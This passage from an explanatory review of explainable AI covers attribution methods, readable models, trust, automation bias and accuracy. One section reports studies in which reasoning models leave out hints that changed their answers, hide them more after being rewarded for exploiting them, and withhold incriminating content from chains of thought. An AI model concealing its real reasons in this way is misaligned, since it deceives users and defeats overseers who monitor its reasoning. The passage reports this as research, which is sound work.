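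Disagreement was worse for news texts, where every word is a feature. Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. But LIME and SHAP ranked features similarly for images when the features were whole regions of the picture (correlation 0.90). Disagreement generally seemed to increase with more features and more complex models.

In a separate online study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They often chose a method because of its theory or publication date (33%), or because the explanation fitted their intuition (32%). Of the fourteen who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven had personal rules for choosing a method, five described no way to decide, and only two proposed measuring how faithful the explanations were.

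Choosing the more intuitive explanation is a bad way to look for faults. According to LIME, one classifier recognised atheism by the word "Posting", and this explanation was useful because it was so implausible. A developer who also had a more plausible explanation from another method might have believed that one instead.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This would spare data scientists some hard choices, but agreement doesn't show that the explanations are right, since two methods can both be wrong in the same way.

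### What attributions provably cannot tell people

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that some popular feature attribution methods can fail even when applied correctly. Their theorem is about how a small change in an input would affect the output, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's score.

An invented example with a single input shows the problem. Suppose applicants earn 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 thousand, each equally often, and the lender requires a score of 10. It could be using either of these models:

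| Income (thousands) | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model A | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 23 | 11 |
| Score from model B | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 15 | 11 |

An applicant who earns 40 thousand scores 9 under both models, 2 below average. Income is the only input, so SHAP gives it −2 either way. She might conclude that she needs to earn more. A rise to 50 thousand would get her the loan under model A, but under model B it would lower her score to 7, and she would have got the loan if she had earned only 30 thousand. She can't tell from the SHAP value which model the lender uses.

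The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for a case and the model's average output for a comparison group. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, the method gives each input the same attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradients along a path from a comparison case to the actual one.

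Bilodeau and colleagues make two further assumptions. First, they assume that the input can vary continuously around the case and that the comparison group includes values outside the range the question is about. Second, they assume that the model comes from a family flexible enough to behave in any of the ways in question near the case and vary freely elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this second condition, but linear models don't.

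Under these assumptions, for every way the model could behave near the case and every possible attribution, some model in the family has both. So anyone who tries to infer the behaviour from the attribution alone faces this limit:

worst-case specificity ≤ 1 − worst-case sensitivity.

Suppose a person uses an attribution to judge whether more income raises or lowers a model's score. Sensitivity is her chance of recognising a model in which more income raises the score, and specificity is her chance of recognising one in which it lowers the score. If her sensitivity is at least 70% for every model of the first kind, she will wrongly say "raises" about 70% of the time or more for some models of the second kind. She could do as well by ignoring the attribution and saying "raises" at random 70% of the time.

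This worst-case result does not prove that SHAP usually misleads people, and SHAP might work better on the models a lender would actually train than on model B. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether attributions showed which way the output would move when an input changed, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

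People use SHAP to answer such questions, though it seems fair to say that it was never meant to, since it divides up the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues, for example, cite a study of cancer trials that took near-zero attributions to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on patients' survival.

They recommend testing the model directly. For example, a lender can find out whether income matters by changing it and running the model again. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect a model's sensitivity to any of ten inputs more than 90% of the time without false alarms, as long as its output can't change too abruptly. A lender can do that many runs, but a refused applicant has no access to the model. A counterfactual explanation gives her one result of this kind. If the lender really ran the model with an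 income of 60 thousand, the explanation is correct about that change, but she learns nothing about other changes.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result that applies even to very simple functions if they contain a group of correlated features. Its partial remedy is to give shares to groups of features instead of single ones. For example, if a lender deducts 6 extra points for the combination of low income and two missed payments, an explanation could assign those points to the pair rather than split them arbitrarily.

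### Using a readable model instead

These problems support Rudin's call for readable models in high-stakes decisions. According to Hase and Bansal, she sees post-hoc explanations as potentially misleading approximations. There is also a logical argument for her position. If an explanation matched the opaque model in every case, the lender could use it instead of the model. Otherwise, the explanation is sometimes wrong, and the applicant can't tell whether it is wrong in her case.

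The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. To compare explanations, Krishna and colleagues trained four kinds of model on the data about defendants and on the records of 1,000 German loan applicants. Their accuracy figures are also relevant to this objection.

| Model | Defendants' risk ratings | German credit risk |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84% | 74% |
| Boosted decision trees | 83% | 69% |
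| Random forest (many decision trees) | 82% | 75% |
| Neural network | 84% | 70% |

Logistic regression, the simplest of the four, matched the neural network on one dataset and beat it on the other. This is weak evidence for simple models in general. The German test set had only 200 applicants, so the lead of four percentage points amounts to eight people. The defendants' ratings came from another program, and imitating a program may be easier than predicting who will actually reoffend. Still, neither result suggests that a lender needs a neural network.

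Hase and Bansal's prototype model was more ambitious because it handled text as well as tables. It classified each case by its closest known example. It was right on 80.6% of film reviews and 81.9% of income records, slightly below the ordinary networks' 80.9% and 83.5%. A neural network calculated which example was closest, so people could see the example but not why the model rated it as similar.

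In other tasks the cost may be larger, and if a readable system would miss more cancers, London's argument applies.

Another reply is that a model people can read in principle may not help them in practice. The German credit data has 20 features, and participants in the apartment experiments had trouble with only eight features. They also struggled to spot the model's mistakes, which counts against the assumption that decision-makers will use a model well if they can see how it works.

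But the same experiments also provide good evidence for Rudin's view. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that they could design the trap apartments only because they could read the formula and see that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. A developer could find the fault the same way and correct it before anyone used the model. So the case for readable models seems stronger for developers and auditors, who have time to study the formula, than for a loan officer with a queue of applications. For decisions based on tables of data, such as lending, it seems reasonable to try a readable model first and use an opaque one only if it proves clearly more accurate.

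### Reasons that language models write for their own answers

Nobody has yet built a readable formula that can do what a large language model does. But these models can write out reasons for their answers, and these reasons are much easier to read than a chart of attributions. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before answering, and the long written reasoning that results is called a chain of thought.

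The prediction test also works for written explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* cites a 2025 study by Limpijankit and colleagues that found explanations helped more in tasks that depend on skill than in those that depend on knowledge.

Faithfulness is harder to test, because researchers can't easily interpret a model's internal computation and compare it with the text. According to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), they usually look for inconsistent behaviour instead. For example, a model may give the same answer to two questions that should have opposite answers, and justify it differently each time. The paper finds that reasoning models are generally more faithful than other language models, but not entirely so.

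Another way to check whether a model's explanation gives its real reasons is to add a hint to the question. Suppose a loan officer asks a language model whether to approve an application, and it recommends approval. She asks again about the same application but adds that she is inclined to refuse it, and now the model recommends refusal. Her remark probably changed the answer, so an explanation that mentions only the applicant's income probably leaves out the reason for the change.

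Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and checked whether models acknowledged the hints that influenced their answers (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39%. Explanations that left out these hints were longer than those that acknowledged them, so length and detail are no sign of honesty. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

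Young repeated the experiment with 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using the same six kinds of hint and 498 questions. Hints influenced the answer in 10,276 of the 41,832 runs. In these runs, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method predicted a model's faithfulness better than size did.

Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time, compared with 53.9% for hints that invited them to agree with the user. The 53.9% figure is worrying for the loan officer because people who ask for advice often reveal what they already think.

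These results look better than the 2025 ones, but they aren't good evidence of a trend. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and that the classifiers hardly agreed on the hints that invited agreement. The models also differed.

Whether users see the chain of thought may matter more than which model they use. Young searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of what had influenced the answer in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the influence and then suppress mention of it. Some of the gap may simply be due to length, since a longer text has more chances to contain a keyword. Either way, a loan officer who reads only the final answer will usually not learn that her remark affected it.

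Baker and colleagues, cited by Young, argue that a chain of thought can help people notice dangerous behaviour even when it is not entirely faithful to the model's internal computation. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.

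The loan officer can check some of the model's stated reasons, such as that the applicant has missed two payments, whether or not those reasons influenced its answer. But to find out whether her own remark influenced the answer, she would do better to repeat the question several times without it than to ask the model for its reasons.

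## Do explanations make people trust AI more, and in the right cases?

People can find an explanation convincing without getting better at predicting the system, as the students who studied film reviews and income records did. An explanation might therefore raise their trust whether or not the system is reliable. A lender that wants its loan officers to accept a new model might welcome any increase in trust, even if it led them to accept more of the model's mistakes.

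### Questionnaires and behaviour

In a trust questionnaire, people rate how much they agree with statements about a system. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on car prices, used a seven-point scale for statements such as "The AI is competent in providing car price estimations". There is no agreed questionnaire. Preliminary results from *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a review of 229 texts, show that researchers ask about trust in many different ways and seldom use standard scales.

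In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain why the trust people report in a system can differ from their reliance on it, which is a behaviour. Someone may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with her, without judging whether its advice is good. She may also have to rely on a system she doesn't trust.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reports two examples from medicine. In one experiment, radiologists thought less of advice that came from an AI but followed it anyway. In a study of dermatologists, trust accounted for at most 24.1% of the variation in reliance.

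Agreement with the AI is a poor measure of reliance too, because people sometimes reach the same answer before they see the advice. The two invented loan officers from earlier each agreed with a model on 87 of 100 loans. If they had written down their own decisions first, and each had already matched the model on 74 of those loans, then the model changed each officer's mind on only 13.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
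|---|---|---|
| Already agreed with the model | 74 | 74 |
| Was wrong and switched to the model's right answer (of 18) | 13 | 8 |
| Was right and kept that answer against the model's wrong one (of 8) | 8 | 3 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 83 | 73 |

Ten of the 22 experiments use measures like those in the two middle rows, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. When the model contradicts them, Officer A accepts 72% of its right answers and rejects all of its wrong ones, while Officer B accepts 44% of the right answers and rejects 38% of the wrong ones. A questionnaire might not show this difference, since both officers could give the model the same score.

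### The average link between explanations and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, assuming the true correlation varies from study to study. The estimate is 0.204 if the true correlation is the same in every study.

Both figures are small. Squaring 0.196 shows that about 4% of the variation in trust is associated with differences in explainability. If the whole correlation came from comparing two equal-sized groups, one with explanations and one without, and trust scores were normally distributed, a random person from the group with explanations would trust the system more than a random person from the other group about 61% of the time. That figure would be 50% if explanations made no difference.

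Results also vary widely around this average. Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78%, which means that about 78% of the variation in the studies' results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Two recent experiments show how much results can differ. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people searched for the best settings with a program that suggested which ones to try next. Adding an explanation raised their trust scores, whether it consisted of rules, a picture or written text. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested a program that chooses actions based on explicit beliefs and goals. Full explanations lowered trust compared with no explanation, even though the system was trustworthy. Trust was higher when the explanation gave only the reason the program had chosen one action over another. The paper speculates that long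 or complex explanations may reduce trust.

A pooled correlation can't show that explanations cause trust unless the individual studies can. If experimenters randomly choose who gets an explanation, a difference in trust probably comes from the explanation. But if people rate both how well a system explains itself and how much they trust it, those who like the system may rate it highly on both.

A rise in trust scores after an explanation can be hard to interpret. In the experiment with three formats, people's scores for "propensity to trust" also rose. Romeo and Conti describe this propensity as a psychological trait, which a single explanation should not change. Perhaps people had become more favourable to the program in general and answered every question accordingly.

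### Feeling that the AI is transparent

The car-price experiment collected both kinds of evidence. Two hundred online participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. About half of them also saw SHAP values for a few features of each car. The model was originally 98% accurate, but Matschak and colleagues altered some of its input data so that it was right only half the time. Participants never learned whether their answers were right, and they filled in the questionnaire after the last car.

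Trust was hardly related to whether people had seen an explanation. The correlation between getting explanations and thinking the AI competent was only 0.10, which chance could easily produce with 200 people. Explanations did make the AI seem somewhat more transparent (correlation 0.23), and people who found the AI more transparent also thought it much more competent (correlation 0.77).

Matschak and colleagues then estimated how perceived transparency might affect automation bias, which they measured by how often people switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. A positive estimate in the table means more of these switches.

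| Path from perceived transparency to wrong switches | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI responsible for the outcome | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

On this account, people who find an AI transparent may recognise some of its errors. But they also think it more competent and feel less responsible for the result, and both make them more likely to accept its other errors. Perceived transparency was associated just as strongly with switches from wrong to right answers (0.174), so people who found the AI more transparent seem to have switched more often in both directions.

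Explanations could plausibly cause automation bias in this way, but the experiment doesn't establish that they did. People answered the questionnaire last, so they may have called the AI competent to justify having followed it. The correlation between getting explanations and making wrong switches was only 0.105, again small enough to be due to chance.

There is also some evidence against a role for responsibility. In a 2023 experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, described by Romeo and Conti, 93 people selected job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard. Emphasising their responsibility did not detectably make them check the AI's recommendations more thoroughly, but telling them that the AI might make errors did.

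### What 35 studies of automation bias found

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies of automation bias with 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often don't reduce the bias, and sometimes make it worse. Vered and colleagues (2023), for example, argue that explanations reinforced unwarranted trust in the AI. Cecil and colleagues (2024) instead attribute the problem to mental effort, because complex explanations were harder to process in their study of personnel selection. The maze experiments are among the exceptions, since highlighting a path reduced overreliance on the AI when the mazes were hard.

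First impressions can matter more than explanations. In a 2022 experiment by Nourani and colleagues, people who saw an AI system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. Explanations made people more confident in themselves but did not remove either effect.

People also don't necessarily trust the designs that help them most. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked 199 people to choose substitutes for ingredients in meals. Participants preferred and trusted simple explanations more than designs that made them think harder, even though the latter reduced overreliance on the AI. A company that chose between these designs by questionnaire would probably pick one that leaves users more likely to overrely on the AI.

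Three of the 35 studies found no general automation bias. Their participants, who included 124 police officers, mostly accepted advice that matched what they already believed and were sceptical of the rest. Romeo and Conti reply that these studies do not account for people who say they are reluctant to follow AI advice but then follow it when it is wrong, as the radiologists did.

The review covers only studies that looked for automation bias or overreliance, so it is a poor guide to how often explanations cause either. It also leaves out conference papers, which make up much of the recent research on reliance that Raees and Papangelis found.

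### Reasons with no content

An officer might read that the model recommends refusing an applicant "because she is in the refusal category". This sounds like a reason but only repeats the recommendation. If such a statement raised trust as much as a real explanation, people would be trusting the model more because they were given a reason, whatever it said.

People can trust meaningless explanations, according to earlier research cited in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024). Psychologists call such filler "placebic" information, a term that Langer, Blank and Chanowitz used in a 1978 study of how people respond to one another. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) cites that study and a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues of placebic explanations in intelligent systems.

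Explanations don't always make people trust AI more. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers that were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some people saw explanations that reflected how the classifier worked, some saw random ones and some saw none. Neither kind of explanation raised people's reported trust in any classifier, and adding an explanation to the most accurate one lowered it.

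Judging by their behaviour, people trusted the 76% classifier most when its explanations were faithful and mistrusted it most when they were random. So nonsensical explanations can lower trust in a system that makes mistakes. But this mistrust would not help anyone find the wrong predictions, because a random explanation is just as nonsensical when the prediction is right. People didn't trust the 3% classifier whatever explanations it gave, presumably because they could see that its answers were wrong, which the engineer who gets a pump alert can't do.

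A random explanation also differs from an empty one because people can notice that random reasons make no sense, whereas an empty reason such as "she is in the refusal category" gives them nothing to object to. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) included placebo explanations in an experiment in which 220 psychiatrists chose antidepressants. Romeo and Conti report that the explanations with the least information were the most misleading when the AI was wrong. This fits the idea that empty reasons can persuade people, though a simple explanation isn't necessarily empty.

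Explanations may also have little effect on trust because many people need no reason to follow an AI. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites studies in which people tended to trust algorithmic recommendations without being told how the algorithm worked. The effect of an explanation can also depend on its type and the question being answered. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) studied answers that a language model writes from retrieved documents. Naming the sources raised trust more than other explanations did, but only for factual or technical questions. For subjective questions, people largely ignored the sources. Participants' trust did not always match the quality of the answer.

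### More confidence without more accuracy

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. They gave 27 master's students up to 16 visual puzzles, each a grid of patterns with one panel missing and eight possible answers. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw either a written rationale or a heat map of the parts of the image that most affected the AI's output. They could change their answer after each step and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. The screen showed that the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

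| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| With the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| With the explanation added | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points and left confidence almost unchanged. The explanation then raised confidence by 0.2 points (p = 0.01) but did not improve accuracy.

Explanations also didn't help the students tell right advice from wrong. In 206 cases, a student's first answer differed from the AI's. When the AI was wrong, 33.7% of the students' answers were right both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, the share of right answers fell slightly, from 64.8% to 62.0%.

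People's confidence in their own answers affects how much they rely on the AI, though it isn't the same as trust in the AI. When the AI disagreed with them, students who were least sure of their first answer switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time, compared with 36% for those who were most sure.

The study is small, and every student saw the explanation last. No group looked at the puzzle a third time without an explanation, so some of the added confidence may have come from spending longer on it. Even so, an officer's feeling that an explanation made her surer of a decision is weak evidence that it made the decision better.

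### When people should trust the AI more

More trust can also help people who underuse good advice. In the hotel-review experiment, participants usually kept their own answer when they disagreed with a much more accurate system. Almost any explanation that persuaded them to switch more often would have raised their accuracy, even if it was uninformative.

Switching to the AI's answer in every disagreement helps people whose final decisions in those cases would otherwise be right less often than the AI. The invented loan officers disagree with their model on 26 loans, and the model is right on 18 of them. An explanation that made them switch every time would raise Officer B from 73 correct decisions to 80. It would lower Officer A from 83 to 80, because she already rejects all eight of the model's wrong answers in those disagreements. A lender that measured only the average effect on its staff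 could miss that its best officers were making worse decisions.

Experiments differ in how much extra trust the AI deserves. In the car-price experiment, the average participant made about one wrong switch and 0.6 right ones, so the advice did slightly more harm than good. In the puzzle study, the students had little to gain from trusting the AI more. The percentages imply that it was right in 108 of the 206 disagreements, so if the students had always accepted its answer, they would have been right in 52% of these cases, compared with 50% after seeing it.

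Using empty or inaccurate reasons to win people's trust is risky, even when they ought to follow the advice. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* warns that people who discover that such explanations don't describe how the system behaves may lose trust in it. They might then reject good advice they would otherwise have accepted.

A better explanation would make people follow more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. Cohen and colleagues found this effect in another experiment, in which 80 students each answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI answered six of the ten correctly. The table compares students who saw only the AI's answers with students who also saw rationales written by a language model.

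| | Answer only | Answer and written rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's right answers | 62.5% | 89.2% |
| Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% |

The students given the rationale were the only group in the experiment to score above the AI's own 60%. Rationales by human experts helped less, and students who read them had an overall accuracy of 55.5%. Written rationales may have helped here and not with the puzzles because a logic question is written in words, so a reader can compare each step of the rationale with the text. To check a written account of a visual pattern, the reader has to translate it back into shapes. But the two experiments also used different AI models and explanations, so Cohen and colleagues can't say which difference mattered.

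The rationales did not do much to help students judge when to trust the AI. When the AI was wrong, students who read the rationales still failed to find the right answer more than half the time, and they rated their trust at 4.45 out of 5 on average.

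## Do explanations make decisions more accurate?

An explanation can affect accuracy by changing which of the AI's recommendations a person accepts. For decisions with two options, such as granting or refusing a loan, a short formula connects acceptance to accuracy.

### From acceptance to accuracy

Suppose the AI's advice is right with probability p, and a person accepts it at rate a when it is right and at rate b when it is wrong. With only two options, anyone who rejects wrong advice chooses the right answer, so

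accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b).

The table applies this to a loan officer whose model is right 80% of the time.

| What the officer accepts | a | b | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% of all advice | 85% | 85% | 71% |
| 95% of all advice | 95% | 95% | 77% |
| All advice | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 95% of right advice, half of wrong advice | 95% | 50% | 86% |

If she accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate r, the formula becomes (1 − p) + r × (2p − 1). With this model, every 10 extra points of acceptance add 6 points of accuracy, up to the model's own 80% when she accepts everything. So an explanation that makes people accept all advice more readily cannot make them more accurate than the AI alone.

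To beat the AI, she has to reject more wrong recommendations than right ones:

(1 − p) × (1 − b) > p × (1 − a).

The model here is right four times as often as it is wrong, so to be more accurate than the model, she must reject wrong advice at more than four times the rate at which she rejects right advice. If the model were right 95% of the time, she would need to reject wrong advice at more than 19 times that rate. Complementary performance also requires her to be more accurate than she would be alone, which is the harder condition if she is already more accurate than the model.

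The formula also shows what an explanation contributes:

change in accuracy = p × (change in a) − (1 − p) × (change in b).

Suppose 80% of the AI's advice is right, and an explanation makes the officer accept 5 percentage points more of the right advice and 15 points more of the wrong advice. Her accuracy rises by 1 point (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 15 = 4 − 3), even though she has become worse at telling right advice from wrong. The more often the AI is right, the more easily an explanation can raise accuracy just by persuading people to accept the AI's advice.

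When a question has more than two possible answers, a person who rejects the AI's wrong advice can still choose another wrong answer. This makes it harder to outperform the AI on a test with five possible answers than on a yes-or-no loan decision.

### The average effect

Haag's meta-analysis of 27 articles gives the best available estimate of how much explanations add to accuracy. It compares people who had an AI with explanations to people who had no help (about 4,589 participants) and to people who saw the AI's advice without an explanation (about 7,706 participants).

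People who had AI support with explanations scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people with no help (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76), but only 0.09 higher than people who had AI support without explanations (0.01 to 0.16). A standard deviation is the typical spread of scores within a group, and using it as the unit makes it possible to combine experiments with different tasks.

The size of these effects in percentage points depends on how much people's scores vary. In a 2026 experiment on used-car prices, the standard deviation of participants' accuracy was 11.5 percentage points. With that spread, an effect of 0.52 equals about 6 percentage points and an effect of 0.09 about 1. If scores are normally distributed, an effect of 0.09 means that a random person with explanations would score higher than a random person with AI-only support about 52.5% of the time.

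The larger figure doesn't show that explanations improve accuracy, because it includes the benefit of the AI's advice. A vendor could truthfully report that its AI with explanations made users much more accurate than colleagues working without AI, even if nobody read the explanations.

| Explained AI compared with AI-only support | Difference in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
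| Studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| All except those at high risk | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Example-based explanations | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual explanations | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear random assignment or from excluding participants after the experiment had begun. The difference was 0.05 in the 17 studies at low risk, which could easily be due to chance, and 0.28 in the four at high risk. In the comparison with unaided people, however, the benefit was larger in the studies at low risk than in those that raised some concerns, so the value of AI advice itself doesn't seem to depend on weak studies.

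Feature attribution is the only type of explanation with a clear positive effect, but this doesn't show that it works better than the others. The estimates for the other two types are much less precise, and the differences between all three could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). Haag attributes this to the task, since the same type of explanation can suit one task and not another. Thinking through "what if" cases may help someone exploring how a system behaves but can be useless to someone who has to classify comments quickly.

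About half the variation in results between studies reflects real differences rather than chance (I² = 50%). Most of this came from five unusual results among the 68 comparisons. When Haag removed them, I² fell to 15% and the average effect hardly changed, at 0.10. The remaining results look like a fairly consistent small benefit. However, removing outliers always makes results look more alike, and the five may include cases where explanations really did help or harm.

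Haag included only classification tasks, in which people choose among fixed options and each answer is right or wrong, so the result may not apply to estimating a house price or ranking job candidates. Haag also left out experiments that gave explanations after the task to help people learn for the next one. He measured only accuracy, so an explanation that let people decide equally well in half the time would have counted as having no effect.

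### What other reviews found

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier and much smaller review, found a similar result. Across its nine articles, the estimated benefit of AI support with explanations was 0.59 over no help and 0.07 over AI support without explanations. The interval for the second estimate ran from −0.15 to 0.30, so it was unclear whether explanations helped at all. Haag's larger sample narrowed that interval but barely changed the estimate. The two reviews share some experiments, so they don't independently confirm each other.

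Schemmer and colleagues also calculated that the true effect of explanations in a new study would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74, so adding explanations to a system could lead to a sizeable loss or gain. The most favourable result, 1.36, came from an experiment on choosing insulin doses, but that comparison had only 15 people with explanations and 8 without.

Experiments in this area are often too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.09, an experiment would need roughly 1,900 people in each group. With 100 per group, it can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 or larger. A single small experiment that finds no significant effect is therefore compatible with Haag's average, and one that does find a significant effect has probably overestimated its size.

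Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) applied a stricter standard in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They pooled 106 experiments and compared people working with an AI to whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did better than the people alone (by 0.64 standard deviations) but worse than the better of the two (by 0.23). Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference. This comparison is a less precise test of explanations than Haag's, because the experiments also differed in many other ways. They nevertheless suggest that researchers should give explanations less attention.

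Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered more. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were more accurate than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
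|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This fits the formula, since someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding which recommendations to reject. According to Buschmeyer, Zenner and Hatfield (2024), who reviewed 44 articles on decision support for experts, people and AI together do better than either alone when both perform at similarly high levels.

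### Experiments where the AI was no better than people

Many early studies of explanations gave people an AI that was much better at the task than they were. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed recent studies that reported a benefit from explanations and found that in every one, the AI would have done better alone. In one study, people judged 51.1% of hotel reviews correctly on their own and 74.6% with an AI and its explanations, but the AI alone was right about 87% of the time. In such a task, an explanation can appear to help just by persuading people to accept the AI's answers.

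Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Online participants, around 100 in each condition, judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 LSAT questions. They learned after every review whether they had been right and could earn a bonus, but not by copying the AI.

The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, either for the AI's answer only or for its two most likely answers. For the reviews, LIME highlighted the words that most influenced the model. No automated method at the time could explain the LSAT answers well enough, so one researcher wrote short arguments based on a preparation book. The table's averages for people are approximate and come from Schemmer and colleagues' data.

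| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| People alone | 82% | 87.5% | 58% |
| With the AI's answer and confidence | 89% | 90.5% | 69.5% |
| With an explanation of its answer added | 88% | 92% | 68.5% |
| With explanations of its two likeliest answers added | 87.5% | 91% | 68% |

People working with the AI did better on all three tasks than people or the AI alone, which is rare in this field. But they did so without explanations, and adding explanations made no significant difference.

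In tasks using beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. With an AI that wasn't much better than its users, these effects roughly cancelled out in the average.

Book reviews were an exception, where explanations raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this happened because most people could see the AI's mistakes on these reviews and learned to rely on it less, but they didn't test this.

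Whether the comparison group sees confidence scores also matters. Because these scores vary from case to case, people can already use them to decide which recommendations to doubt. An explanation has more to add when people would otherwise see only the AI's answer, as in some of the studies that Haag pooled.

### The same pattern with a language model

Bansal and colleagues' highlights came from an older kind of AI. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1, which can write explanations in ordinary sentences. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. Participants had some experience buying or assessing used cars but weren't dealers. Three car experts had judged the prices beforehand, and the researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right on 75% of them.

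One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. A second group also saw a written explanation of it. A third saw the overall verdict and two further verdicts from GPT-5.1, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the technical details. A fourth saw all three verdicts, with an explanation for each.

| What people saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
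| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 56.2% | 61.8% |
| Overall verdict and explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 63.9% |
| All three verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 63.1% |
| All three verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 66.9% |

Mishra and colleagues found that explanations raised accuracy by about 3 points on average. The increase was significant in their preregistered one-sided test (p = 0.025), though the two-sided interval just reaches zero. They found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

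By the formula, most of the improvement came from people accepting more advice. Between the first and last rows, accuracy rose by 5.1 points and overall acceptance rose by about 9.3 points. If acceptance had risen equally for right and wrong advice, accuracy would have risen by half as much as acceptance, or roughly 4.7 points. Better judgement about which advice to accept therefore accounts for less than half a point of the improvement.

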